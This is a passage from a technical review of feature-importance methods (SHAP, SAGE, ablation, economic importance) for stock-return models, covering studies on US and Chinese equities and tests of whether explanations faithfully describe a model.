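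Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that interventional and conditional SHAP suit different purposes. In a test on loan data, they ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one ranked highly some inputs that had little direct effect on the model. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a lasso. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because the lasso had replaced some of them with correlated genes.

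This reply largely answers the objection, provided the firm reports which version it used. A reviewer who asks what drives the live model needs interventional values, while a researcher looking for anything related to returns may prefer conditional ones. Reporting only that SHAP was used does not identify the version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but the permutation and kernel methods assume independent inputs and therefore compute interventional values. Standard TreeSHAP approximates conditional values but always assigns zero to an input that no tree uses.

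### Large contributions that make forecasts worse

SHAP divides up forecasts without checking whether they were right. An input with no real relation to returns can rank highly if the model learned a large weight for it by chance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a score called SAGE that divides accuracy instead. Its payoff is the reduction in loss, such as squared error, compared with forecasting the average every time:

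$$v(S) = E\big[\ell(\bar f, r)\big] - E\big[\ell(f_S(x_S), r)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $r$ is the actual return, $\bar f$ is the average forecast and $f_S$ is the model with the inputs outside $S$ averaged out.

The next table shows how far the two scores can differ for a linear model with independent, normally distributed inputs, assuming monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%. Weights are in standard deviations. Turnover has no true relation to returns, but its weight in the model is 0.060.

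| Input | Model's weight | True weight | Mean absolute SHAP (points of return) | SAGE (points of R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Turnover | 0.060 | 0 | 0.48 | −0.36 |
| V | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

SHAP ranks turnover above V, although the forecasts would be better without turnover. Of the two Shapley scores, only SAGE shows this. Shuffling turnover would not show this either, because it replaces one set of useless values with another and leaves the weight on turnover in place, so the expected score is zero.

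This warning appears only when SAGE is computed on data that the model has not seen. On the data used to fit the model, turnover would score +0.36 because the chance relation is present there. Even unseen data may not be enough, since over 420 months of a single index, turnover would get a positive score by luck about one time in four.

Covert and colleagues also used SAGE to find corrupted data. They tested a bank-marketing model on data in which the month was off by one, or call length was in seconds or hours instead of minutes. In each case, the corrupted input's SAGE value differed noticeably from its value on the validation data. A fund could use the same check to detect when a vendor has changed the units of turnover without notice.

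SAGE was only slightly better than permutation importance, which shuffles inputs, at predicting which groups of inputs would forecast well on the bank data, and it was marginally worse on a set of credit data. Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of inputs and correlated each model's performance with the total score of its inputs. On the bank data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance.

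SAGE involves the same choice about absent inputs. Its definition draws absent values conditional on the known ones, but the usual algorithm ignores the known values. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package, calls this marginal SAGE. If the model puts all its momentum weight on M1, marginal SAGE gives M1 0.4 points and M2 zero. Conditional SAGE gives them 0.2 each, and V again ranks first.

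### Objections that limit how to read the values

Kumar and colleagues object to the Shapley formula itself, arguing that additivity suits models that add up effects but is not very informative about others. Suppose a forecast is momentum multiplied by another input, V, and the two are independent with means of zero. If a stock has momentum of 3 and V of 0.1, its forecast is 0.3, and each input gets a Shapley value of 0.15 even though momentum is thirty times V. The even split is defensible because the expected forecast is zero if either input is unknown. But equal Shapley values do not imply that equal changes in the inputs would have equal effects on the forecast.

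Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, ask why an input's importance should depend on every smaller model, including ones that nobody would use. They add that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning by itself. This second objection is weaker when the payoff is R-squared, because the values then add up to the full model's R-squared.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. An input is relevant to a decision if it belongs to a set of inputs whose values guarantee that decision, and dropping any input from the set would lose the guarantee. The paper shows that an irrelevant input can have a non-zero Shapley value, that a relevant one can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*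 (2023) extends such results to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

The mildest case occurs under a simple trading rule in which a fund buys a stock if it has high momentum or is cheap. Each condition holds for half of all stocks, independently of the other. For a stock that has high momentum but is not cheap, momentum alone guarantees the purchase, so valuation is logically irrelevant. Valuation still has a Shapley value of −1/8, because learning that the stock is not cheap lowers the chance of a purchase from 3/4 to 1/2 when its momentum is unknown.

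Defenders can reply that the two measures capture different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this reply and rejects it, partly because earlier researchers had promised that an input with no influence on a prediction would get zero. The objection about that promise is fair, and a value of −1/8 could mislead a portfolio manager who reads it as a reason the fund nearly did not buy. Huang and Marques-Silva also proposed an alternative score consistent with logical relevance, which they expect to be efficient to compute for some models, such as decision trees.

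However, their objection has little bearing on choosing inputs for a return model. They use "feature selection" to mean finding the inputs that account for one decision, not choosing the inputs a model should have. Their definition also suits yes-or-no decisions better than numerical forecasts, since almost any change in an input slightly alters a numerical forecast.

### Objections that defeat SHAP as a selection rule

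In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use simple counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the aims of feature selection. The axioms describe a fair division, whereas selection has to produce a set of inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) similarly notes that the axioms do not apply directly to methods that return a set of inputs, and that their closest equivalents do not single out one best method.

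A redundant input can rank above the inputs that make it redundant. Suppose momentum and V are independent and equally useful, and together capture everything predictable about returns. A vendor sells a composite score, C, equal to their sum plus an error whose variance is a tenth of the sum's.

| Inputs | Share of predictable variation captured |
|---|---|
| Momentum, or V | 50% |
| C | 91% |
| C with momentum, or C with V | 92% |
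| Momentum and V, with or without C | 100% |

With these shares as the payoff, C's Shapley value is 44% and the other two inputs get 28% each. A rule that keeps the two inputs with the highest values therefore picks C and one other, which capture 92%, although the pair without C would capture everything. Ma and Tourani (2020) proved in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* that a redundant input's Shapley value can even exceed the sum of the values of all the necessary inputs.

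Backward elimination that recalculates Shapley values after each removal still works for M1, M2 and V. It fails with the composite because it would remove momentum or V first. Ma and Tourani warn that such a procedure can leave redundant inputs in the final selection.

Zheng and Raskutti's correction, MinShap, replaces the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum, so an input passes only if it adds something to every combination of the others. C fails because it adds nothing once momentum and V are present. The two real inputs pass, but momentum does so narrowly, adding less than one percentage point to C's share of an already tiny R-squared. The method goes wrong with exact copies, because M1 and M2 each add nothing when the other is present. Both score zero, and only V passes.

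In simulations with 20 inputs and 3,000 observations, MinShap generally selected inputs more accurately than the lasso and two other methods. Those simulations had much stronger signals than stock returns do. When Zheng and Raskutti made detection harder by using fewer observations, sampling more orders made MinShap miss more of the real inputs.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from Fryer and colleagues' work that the payoff must match the purpose of the selected set. A fund that wants the best short list should therefore compare short lists. It can first treat M1 and M2 as a single input, which raises momentum's value to 0.4 points and puts it ahead of V. It can then use SAGE on unseen data, with a lenient cut-off, to reduce hundreds of candidates to perhaps a dozen. If it refitted the model on combinations of those and measured each on the validation window,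 it would find that momentum and V together do better than either with C.

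## Which inputs matter for forecasts and for portfolios

Researchers have used shuffling, removal and SHAP to rank hundreds of inputs in models of stock returns. Recent prices and trading activity usually rank above company accounts when the score measures how much each input helps forecast next month's return. The order changes when the score measures how much each input adds to an investor's return after trading costs.

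### The ranking by Gu, Kelly and Xiu

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, compared linear models, decision trees and neural networks on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. In the test years, 1987–2016, their best network had a monthly out-of-sample R-squared of 0.40%. Barendse and Cheng later used the same design and the same 94 company characteristics.

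To score the characteristics, they ranked all stocks on each one every month and scaled the ranks from −1 to 1. They then set one characteristic at a time to zero (the middle rank) for every stock, without refitting the model, and recorded the fall in R-squared. Price trends ranked highest, including the past month's return, the past year's return and the highest recent daily return. Liquidity measures such as turnover, company size and the bid-ask spread came next, then risk measures such as volatility. Valuation ratios and accounting figures ranked lower. The models largely agreed on this order, though the penalised linear models relied more on momentum and reversal, and the trees and networks used a wider range of inputs.

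The design of the test partly explains the result. The target was the one-month return, which favours inputs that change quickly, while accounting figures change only when a company reports. Every stock also counted equally in the error, so the many small companies had a large influence. *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that machine-learning forecasts often succeed because of short-lived characteristics that work best among small, illiquid stocks.

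Gu, Kelly and Xiu also calculated their scores on the data used to fit the models. Jo and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, found that such in-sample scores overfit and give little reliable guidance on which characteristics add economic value. The ranking is therefore good evidence of what the models used but weaker evidence of what made their forecasts accurate.

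### Thirteen inputs in China's A-share market

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*, ran a smaller test on mainland China's A-shares, where individual investors do about 80% of the trading. They started with 3,632 stocks from 2009 to 2019. After cleaning, they had 254,854 monthly observations of 13 inputs:

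- four valuation ratios, comparing price with earnings, book value, sales and cash flow
- turnover, volatility, the latest month's return, and momentum over three, six and twelve months, which they called behavioural inputs
- return on equity and net profit margin
- company size, measured by market value.

The model, XGBoost, builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It forecast whether a stock would beat the median stock over the next month. Han and colleagues fitted it on 60 months, tested it on the following month, moved the window forward and repeated this for 55 test months, from December 2014 to June 2019. They used the same settings in every window, fixed in advance at 200 trees with four levels each.

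The model had an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.547, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.532 to 0.563. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen stock that beat the median higher than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Buying the top fifth of stocks and shorting the bottom fifth would have earned 2.38% a month before costs, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.23. China restricts short selling, so few investors could have traded this way. The top fifth alone beat an equally weighted portfolio of all the stocks by 1.48% a month.

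Han and colleagues computed SHAP values for the test-month forecasts and averaged their magnitudes. Behavioural inputs received 58.2% of the total, size 16.4%, profitability 14.7% and valuation 10.7%. The abstract attributes the 58.2% to turnover and momentum, but the four turnover and momentum inputs account for only about 44%. Volatility and the latest month's return make up the rest of the 58.2%.

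The number of inputs in each group also affects the comparison. Six of the 13 inputs are behavioural, so that group would have had a 46% share if every input had counted equally. Valuation, with four inputs, would have had 31%. Measured against these shares, valuation did much worse and the behavioural group only moderately better. Size had almost the same share as turnover, the top input, which a headline about behavioural signals would not show.

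The importance shares also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the forecast. High turnover raised the forecasts in this model, but earlier research cited by Han and colleagues found that high turnover in China preceded lower returns. A firm that told clients only that turnover was the most important input would hide this disagreement.

### What the SHAP and ablation rankings imply

Han and colleagues also ran an ablation test, in which they dropped a group of inputs, refitted the model in every window and measured the change in AUC. The table shows these changes beside the SHAP shares for the same groups.

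| Group dropped | Share of SHAP total | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum (three inputs) | 27.2% | −0.0032 |
| Turnover | 16.5% | −0.0037 |
| Size | 16.4% | −0.0092 |
| Profitability (two inputs) | 14.7% | −0.0051 |
| Valuation (four inputs) | 10.7% | +0.0009 |
| Volatility | 7.8% | +0.0004 |
| Latest month's return | 6.5% | −0.0015 |

The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.54. Han and colleagues infer from the differences which inputs can replace one another. The model relied heavily on turnover and momentum, but dropping either reduced performance only slightly, so they argue that correlated inputs replaced the missing one when the model was refitted. Dropping size or profitability reduced performance more, so they call these inputs hard dependencies. They suggest that a firm could use the comparison to judge how well its system would perform if it lost an input.

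The substitution argument is plausible, and exact copies such as M1 and M2 would produce this pattern. But SHAP doesn't measure accuracy, so an input can also have a large SHAP share and little effect on accuracy when removed because the model uses it badly. Valuation may be an example, since the AUC rose slightly without it. Han and colleagues could test for substitution directly by dropping turnover, momentum and volatility together. If these inputs replace one another, the AUC should fall by much more than 0.0065, the sum of the separate changes.

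With only seven groups, two random orderings would have a rank correlation of at least 0.54 about one time in eight. The differences in AUC are also small. The largest fall, 0.0092, is less than the distance from the average AUC to either end of its confidence interval. Comparing two models on the same months is more precise than that interval suggests, but the changes of less than 0.001 for valuation and volatility are too small to interpret.

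The ablation results also understate the damage from a sudden data failure. They come from a model refitted without turnover, which makes more use of the other inputs. If the turnover feed fails overnight, the live model still has trees that were fitted with turnover. To limit the loss to the amount in the table, a firm would need a standby model already fitted without that input.

Another weakness is that the sample leaves out companies that were later delisted. Han and colleagues accept that this may inflate returns but argue that it does not affect the ranking of inputs. That is doubtful, because small and unprofitable companies are more likely to be delisted. Including them would probably change the scores for size and profitability the most, and these are the inputs whose removal reduced performance the most.

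### Rankings with 166 and 209 characteristics

Larger sets of inputs have given similar results. *Significance of predictors* (2026, *Annals of Operations Research*) re-examined 166 characteristics that earlier researchers had linked to stock returns. SHAP ranked momentum and trading-based inputs highest. This ranking held in several models, so it is less likely to be an artefact of one algorithm. Ensembles (models that combine many simpler ones) and deep networks generalised best across different measures of return.

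*Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Demirbaga and Xu, 2024) used 209 characteristics of US stocks from March 1957 to December 2022 to forecast the next month's return. In its XGBoost model, the top three inputs were the highest return during the past month, the share price relative to its 52-week high, and twelve-month momentum. The average absolute SHAP values of these three inputs totaled slightly more than 0.09, compared with about 0.06 for the 200 lowest-ranked inputs. A single decision tree had the same top three in a different order.

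The rankings differed for two other models. A nearest-neighbour model, which forecasts a stock's return from those of similar stocks, ranked short interest, revenue growth and the company's age highly. A neural network also relied mostly on company fundamentals. Both forecast much less accurately than XGBoost, and the network did worse than a constant forecast even after tuning. Demirbaga and Xu therefore gave more weight to the tree-based rankings, which is reasonable, since the inputs a poor model relies on tell us little about returns.

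The accuracy of the best model is a bigger concern. XGBoost had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.761 before tuning, roughly 190 times the 0.40% that Gu, Kelly and Xiu obtained with similar data. That is also hard to reconcile with the trading results. If monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 10%, forecasts with an R-squared of 0.8 would separate the returns of the top and bottom tenths of stocks by about 31 percentage points a month. A strategy earning that much would need a monthly volatility of about 65% to have the Sharpe ratio of 1.67 that Demirbaga and Xu report for their best model.

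One possible cause is the data split, which was 70% for fitting, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The paper does not state that the test months came last. If the split was random, the model could have learned about a test month from other stocks in the same month. Whatever the cause, these results only weakly support the ranking.

Demirbaga and Xu's account of the direction of each input's effect is also unreliable. For XGBoost, the plot of individual SHAP values linked a price near the 52-week high to higher forecasts, but they concluded from a chart of average signed values that the same input lowered returns. An average signed SHAP value is not a reliable guide to direction, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Plotting each SHAP value against the input's value is a better method.

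### Whether selecting inputs by SHAP improves forecasts

Demirbaga and Xu also tested whether SHAP could improve a model. They took the top 20 inputs, used an optimiser to adjust their weights to reduce the forecast error, and refitted the model. Compared with a conventionally tuned model that used all the inputs, XGBoost's R-squared rose from 0.796 to 0.815 and its Sharpe ratio from 1.618 to 1.670. The other three models also improved.

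This tests emphasising inputs more than selecting them, because the less important inputs stayed in the model. It also leaves unclear whether SHAP caused the gain, since the SHAP-guided version received an extra round of optimisation. A fairer comparison would apply the same procedure to 20 inputs drawn at random. If that raised the R-squared just as much, the gain would be due to the extra optimisation rather than to SHAP. The doubts about an R-squared near 0.8 apply to both versions.

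Zhang (2025), in *Stock Return Forecasting Using SHAP-Based Feature Selection and Risk-Controlled Portfolio Construction*, trained a model similar to XGBoost, kept the five inputs with the highest SHAP values and retrained the model on those alone. A monthly portfolio of the top-ranked stocks, with a rule to limit losses, beat a market benchmark. But the full set of inputs might have beaten it by more, and the loss rule may account for part of the gain. Zhang would need to run the full model through the same trading rules to measure the effect of selection.

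Jo and Kim's results are more useful to a fund that wants a shorter list. They measured importance out-of-sample by economic criteria and found that some predictors consistently made performance worse. Removing them improved risk-adjusted returns. As with any search over inputs, a fund that copies this approach should measure the improvement in a later period than the one it used to choose predictors.

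### Where the forecast rankings agree

The next table compares the leading inputs. It includes the study by Dai and colleagues, which used 8,639 articles and 31 candidate inputs to forecast weekly oil-futures returns from 2020 to 2025. In that study, the intensity and uncertainty of news mattered beyond whether the tone was positive or negative.

| Study | Forecast | Leading inputs | Agreement with Gu, Kelly and Xiu |
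|---|---|---|---|
| Gu, Kelly and Xiu | US stocks, next month's return | Price trends, liquidity, volatility | – |
| Han and colleagues | Chinese stocks, beating the median next month | Turnover, size, twelve-month momentum | Close, despite a different market and target |
| *Significance of predictors* | Several measures of stock returns | Momentum, trading-based inputs | Close |
| Demirbaga and Xu, tree models | US stocks, next month's return | Highest past-month return, 52-week high, momentum | Close, but the accuracy is implausibly high |
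| Demirbaga and Xu, other models | The same | Short interest, revenue growth, company age | Poor; these models forecast badly |
| Dai and colleagues | Oil futures, direction next week | Intensity and uncertainty of news | Not comparable; every candidate came from news |

The stock studies do agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. The US studies use overlapping stocks and years, and researchers often include the same characteristics because earlier papers found they worked. The Chinese result provides more independent evidence. Han and colleagues link it to the many retail traders in the Chinese market, but US models favour similar inputs, so heavy retail trading is probably not the whole explanation.

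Which inputs matter also depends on the forecast horizon. Jensen and colleagues found that the function of company characteristics that best predicts near-term returns differs from the one that best predicts returns further ahead. A ranking of inputs for next month's returns may therefore not apply to an investor who holds stocks for a year.

### Dividing a portfolio's performance among its inputs

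Accuracy was a poor guide to trading results in the Chinese data, as it was in Barendse and Cheng's test. A logistic regression on the same 13 inputs had nearly the same AUC as XGBoost (0.546 versus 0.547) but a lower Sharpe ratio (1.34 versus 2.23).

*The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley formula to divide a portfolio's performance among the model's inputs. The value of a subset of inputs is the performance of a portfolio built from forecasts that use only that subset, with the other inputs averaged out. As with other Shapley values, the contributions add up to the total. The method works with any model, trading rule or performance measure, so a fund could apply it to a Sharpe ratio after costs.

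Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested the method with XGBoost and 207 characteristics of US companies. Each month from January 1973 to December 2021, the strategy bought the fifth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the fifth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. They sorted the characteristics into 20 groups and attributed 0.86 of the 1.33 improvement to four of them: risk, earnings, seasonal momentum (based on a stock's past returns in particular calendar months) and ordinary momentum. The sales and ownership groups lowered performance.

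Momentum and risk remain important under this measure, but earnings joins them near the top. One likely reason is the weighting by company size, which makes errors on tiny stocks matter less. The attribution method also affects the result. When Goulet Coulombe and colleagues instead broke the link between each group and the forecasts, one group at a time, the estimated contributions often differed substantially. This method takes less computation, but its contributions do not add up to the portfolio's performance.

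### Equal accuracy, unequal trading costs

In an invented example, the fund with momentum and valuation inputs considers a new input, R, which ranks stocks by how badly they did last month, on the theory that recent losers will recover. R and V, the valuation ratio, each add 0.3 points of R-squared. Buying the best tenth of stocks by either input and shorting the worst tenth earns 0.60% a month before costs. Trading costs 0.20% of the value traded.

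Last month's losers are rarely losers again this month. If R's rankings in successive months are unrelated, only one stock in ten stays in the top tenth by chance, so the fund replaces 90% of its holdings each month. Valuation changes slowly, so the fund replaces only 25% when it ranks stocks by valuation. Each replacement requires four trades, because the fund closes an old position and opens a new one on both the long and the short side.

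| | V | R |
|---|---|---|
| Added R-squared | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Monthly return before costs | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Holdings replaced each month | 25% | 90% |
| Value traded per dollar held long | $1.00 | $3.60 |
| Trading cost | 0.20% | 0.72% |
| Monthly return after costs | 0.40% | −0.12% |

All the accuracy scores would rank V and R equally, but trading on R is profitable only if costs are below about 0.17% of the value traded, compared with 0.60% for V. If the fund has already chosen to buy a stock based on V, R could still help it decide whether to buy this month or next, without adding any trades.

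### Economic feature importance

Jensen and colleagues turn this reasoning into an importance score. They assume an investor who values return after trading costs and dislikes risk. The investor's utility is the average excess return after costs, minus half the risk aversion multiplied by the variance. If $V(s)$ is the highest utility available with all the inputs $s$, and $V(s_{-n})$ is the highest available without input $n$, then the economic feature importance of $n$ is

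$$\iota_n = V(s) - V(s_{-n})$$

When trading costs are small, this is approximately

$$\iota_n \approx \big[v(s) - v(s_{-n})\big] - \big[c(s) - c(s_{-n})\big]$$

Here $v$ is the utility an investor could get if trading were free, and $c$ is the cost of keeping up with changes in the portfolio that would be best if trading were free. An input's importance rises if it improves that portfolio and falls if it makes the portfolio change more often. Importance cannot be negative under this definition, because an investor with perfect knowledge could ignore a useless input. R would have an importance of zero if the fund could use it only for the strategy in the table. The negative scores found by Jo and Kim and by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues arise because real models have to learn from limited data which inputs to ignore.

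Jensen and colleagues tested the idea on US stocks above the median size on the New York Stock Exchange, using 115 characteristics and test years from 1981 to 2020. Their investor has $10 billion by 2020. They assumed that trading 1% of a stock's daily volume moves its price by 0.1%. Buying $5 million of a stock with a daily volume of $500 million therefore costs $5,000. Buying $10 million costs $20,000, because the price moves twice as far and the investor buys twice as much.

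Those costs reduced the Sharpe ratio of the usual strategy, buying the top tenth and shorting the bottom tenth, from 1.10 to −11.87. Jensen and colleagues' preferred method learns the portfolio weights directly instead of forecasting returns, and includes costs in its objective. Costs reduced its Sharpe ratio only from 1.43 to 1.38.

They grouped the characteristics into 13 themes, such as value and momentum. To estimate each theme's importance, they shuffled it as a whole, to limit the substitution effect, and measured the fall in utility. For an investor who traded without costs, the most important themes were value, short-term reversal and low risk. After costs, the most important were quality (measures of how sound and profitable a company is), value and momentum, while reversal hardly mattered.

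Persistence explains much of the change. The correlation between one month's value of an input and the next month's was −0.04 for short-term reversal, 0.87 for twelve-month momentum, 0.93 for the typical quality measure and 0.94 for the ratio of book value to market value. Momentum also benefits from its negative correlation with value, because trades based on one partly offset trades based on the other.

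Two features of the test may exaggerate the contrast. The rankings before and after costs come from different portfolio methods, which may account for some of the difference. Shuffling can also overstate the importance of a persistent theme. When Jensen and colleagues reshuffled quality each month, they made a slow-changing input change quickly, so the portfolio lost the information in quality and also paid for pointless trades. Shuffling reversal adds few such trades, because reversal already changes almost completely from month to month. Refitting the portfolio without each theme would avoid this problem and match the definition more closely.

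Even so, the direction of the result follows from simple arithmetic, as the example with V and R shows. The size of the result depends on how much money the investor manages. At 14% volatility, the preferred method earned 19% a year after costs for an investor with $10 billion and 22% for one with $1 billion. A small fund might keep a fast input that a large one should drop, so a fund that uses economic importance scores to justify its inputs should calculate them for its own size and trading costs.

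## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A ranking of inputs is useful only if it describes the model the fund trades with. An analyst can check a linear regression's ranking against its weights, but there is no known correct ranking to check against for a deep network or a thousand decision trees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that no measure of an explanation's correctness is universally accepted. They also warn that firms can manipulate post-hoc explanations, so a misleading one may look plausible. Researchers therefore work out what should happen if an explanation is right, and check whether it does.

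### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, replacing the top ones should change the forecasts more than replacing others. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the inputs with the explainer, meaning a method such as SHAP or LIME.
2. Replace the values of the top $k$ inputs with their averages or with other stocks' values, leaving the model as it is.
3. Record how far the forecasts move.
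4. Do the same for many random sets of $k$ inputs and compare the results.

The average movement is

$$F(k) = E\big[\,|f(x) - f(x_{-k})|\,\big]$$

where $f(x)$ is the original forecast and $f(x_{-k})$ is the forecast after the replacement. With 20 inputs there are only 1,140 possible sets of three, so an analyst can try them all. An explainer that guessed at random would pick one of the 57 most damaging sets one time in twenty. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies the test to financial text, also removes the $k$ least important inputs. That should change the forecasts very little.

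An explanation that passes identifies inputs that affect the forecasts more than most others. The test does not check their order within the top $k$ or the size of each contribution. For the stock with a 1.7% forecast, momentum contributes +1.2 percentage points and the valuation ratio V contributes −0.5. An explanation that gave momentum only +0.6 would still rank it above V and pass. But setting momentum to its average would lower the forecast by 1.2 points, twice as much as the explanation implies. A stricter measure, infidelity, averages the squared difference between the change in the forecast predicted by the explanation and the actual change.

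Analysts can also keep the top inputs and delete the rest. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the top inputs are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those inputs remain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a fund buys any stock that has high momentum or is cheap, and one stock is both. An explanation that names only momentum passes on sufficiency and fails on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because high momentum alone leads to a purchase, but the fund would still buy the stock without it.

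Some researchers measure the damage as an increase in forecast error. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) does this on four datasets, one of them from the S&P 500. TimeSHAP, an existing explainer, scored 0.0000241 on the S&P 500 data and 14.9 on another dataset, but the two scores are not comparable because the errors are on different scales.

Forecast error is a poor measure for testing explanations of a return model. If the R-squared is 0.7%, deleting every input raises the squared error by only about 0.7%. Deleting an input that the model uses badly, such as turnover in the earlier comparison of SHAP and SAGE, even lowers the error, so a correct explanation that ranked turnover highly would look wrong. Measuring how much the forecasts change avoids this problem because the change does not depend on whether the forecasts were accurate.

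Deletion also creates impossible companies, as Hooker and Mentch found shuffling does. *GRAIL* (2026) replaces the deleted parts of a time series with plausible generated values. On six datasets, the rank correlation between its importance scores and the model's responses was between 0.66 and 0.92, and GRAIL beat twelve other methods on each. However, the test favors GRAIL because it uses the same kind of replacement to compute its scores, and none of the datasets were financial.

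A simpler test is to swap one realistic value for another. *TimeLitmus* (2026), a benchmark covering finance and traffic, tests models that forecast from a time series and an event and also explain their forecasts. In one financial example, two cases had the same 30 days of prices but opposite analyst recommendations. The model's explanations correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but its forecast was the same in both cases. Across the financial tests, models almost always cited the event, but their forecasts varied widely in how often they followed it. In the traffic tests, most models cited the past series more than 90% of the time, but the score for forecasts that behaved as the explanations claimed stayed below 22%.

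### Removing inputs and retraining

Retraining the model avoids testing it on combinations of input values that no real company could have. The analyst removes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, fits a new model, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random inputs. The best-known version of this test is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". A large drop shows that the removed inputs held information the others could not supply.

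But the retrained model is a different model, so the substitution effect can make a correct explanation fail the test. If the live model puts all its momentum weight on M1, a correct explanation ranks M1 first, yet removing M1 does not reduce performance once the retrained model uses M2 instead. A wrong explanation that ranked V first would do better on this test.

Removing M1 and M2 together solves the problem here, but with hundreds of overlapping inputs the analyst would first have to work out which ones to remove together. Retraining is therefore better for deciding whether to keep paying for an input than for checking an explanation of the live model.

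### Synthetic data with a known rule

Researchers can also generate the outcome from a rule they write, so that they know the correct answer. They then fit a model to the data, apply the explainer and compare its feature ranking with the rule. On real data, they can check only whether an explainer gives similar results on different parts of the sample, and *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that a method can be consistently wrong.

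Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, generated 250 datasets resembling loan records. The datasets averaged about 99,000 borrowers and 71 inputs, and about 5% of borrowers defaulted. They controlled each input's importance by setting how much its values overlapped between defaulters and other borrowers, and how many values were noisy, misplaced or missing. They fitted XGBoost and a deep network to the data. SHAP generally matched the true importance ranking better than permutation importance did, especially for XGBoost, but the accuracy of both methods could vary a lot with the dataset and the model.

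This result may not carry over to market models. Correlations between the inputs never exceeded about 10% in either direction, so no two inputs were as closely related as M1 and M2. The "true" ranking is also debatable, because Alonso and Carbó gave the four settings equal weight when adding them up, although a missing value and a noisy one may not do equal harm. Some of the explainers' apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in that ranking.

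*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) gives a recipe that includes correlated inputs. It creates a new input $x_m$ from an existing one, $x_k$, by

$$x_m = \rho\, x_k + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\rho$ is the desired correlation. Setting $\rho$ to 0.99 would turn M1 into a near-copy of itself. A fund could also keep its real inputs, with all their correlations, and simulate only the returns, adding enough noise to bring the R-squared down to 0.7%.

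With that much noise, the fitted model may not learn the rule. If the model gives turnover a large weight by chance, a faithful explanation will show that weight and be wrongly marked as an error when compared with the rule. The analyst should first test the explainer on a model written by hand, whose weights are known. If the explainer passes that test but fails on the fitted model, the error probably comes from what the model learned.

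Success on synthetic data also depends on who designed the data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* tests its method on artificial patterns built from groups of variables over segments of time, which is the structure the method looks for. The paper acknowledges that the test may favour the method.

### Rebuilding the forecasts from the explanation

An explanation of how inputs affect a model's forecasts should contain enough information to reproduce those forecasts. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned each explanation into one curve per input. To forecast a new case, they read each curve at that case's value for the input and added up the readings. They fitted only an overall level, so a good score could not come from the flexibility of a second model.

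Two of the methods Selbæk and Hammer tested produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows the average forecast when an input is set to a given value in every case. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in the forecast from small changes in an input, using only cases that already have similar values, which avoids most impossible combinations of inputs. For SHAP and LIME, they made curves by averaging an input's contributions across cases where it had similar values. The table gives each method's R-squared against the model's own forecasts on unseen data, averaged over four types of model and 13 real datasets, none of them from financial markets.

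| Explanation | Curves as given | Curve values shuffled | Curves rescaled to fit the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling destroyed the scores, so they depended on the content of the curves. LIME improved most after rescaling, because its curves contained useful information but were too flat. SHAP's lead depended on the inputs being related. On synthetic data with independent inputs, partial dependence did slightly better, and Selbæk and Hammer proved that no other sum of single-input curves can reproduce the model more closely than partial dependence when inputs are independent.

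A high score shows that the curves reproduce most of the model's behavior. A low score is harder to interpret because separate curves cannot represent interactions, such as momentum that matters only for cheap stocks, so the model may be impossible to describe this way. The score also does not measure whether a person could understand forty curves.

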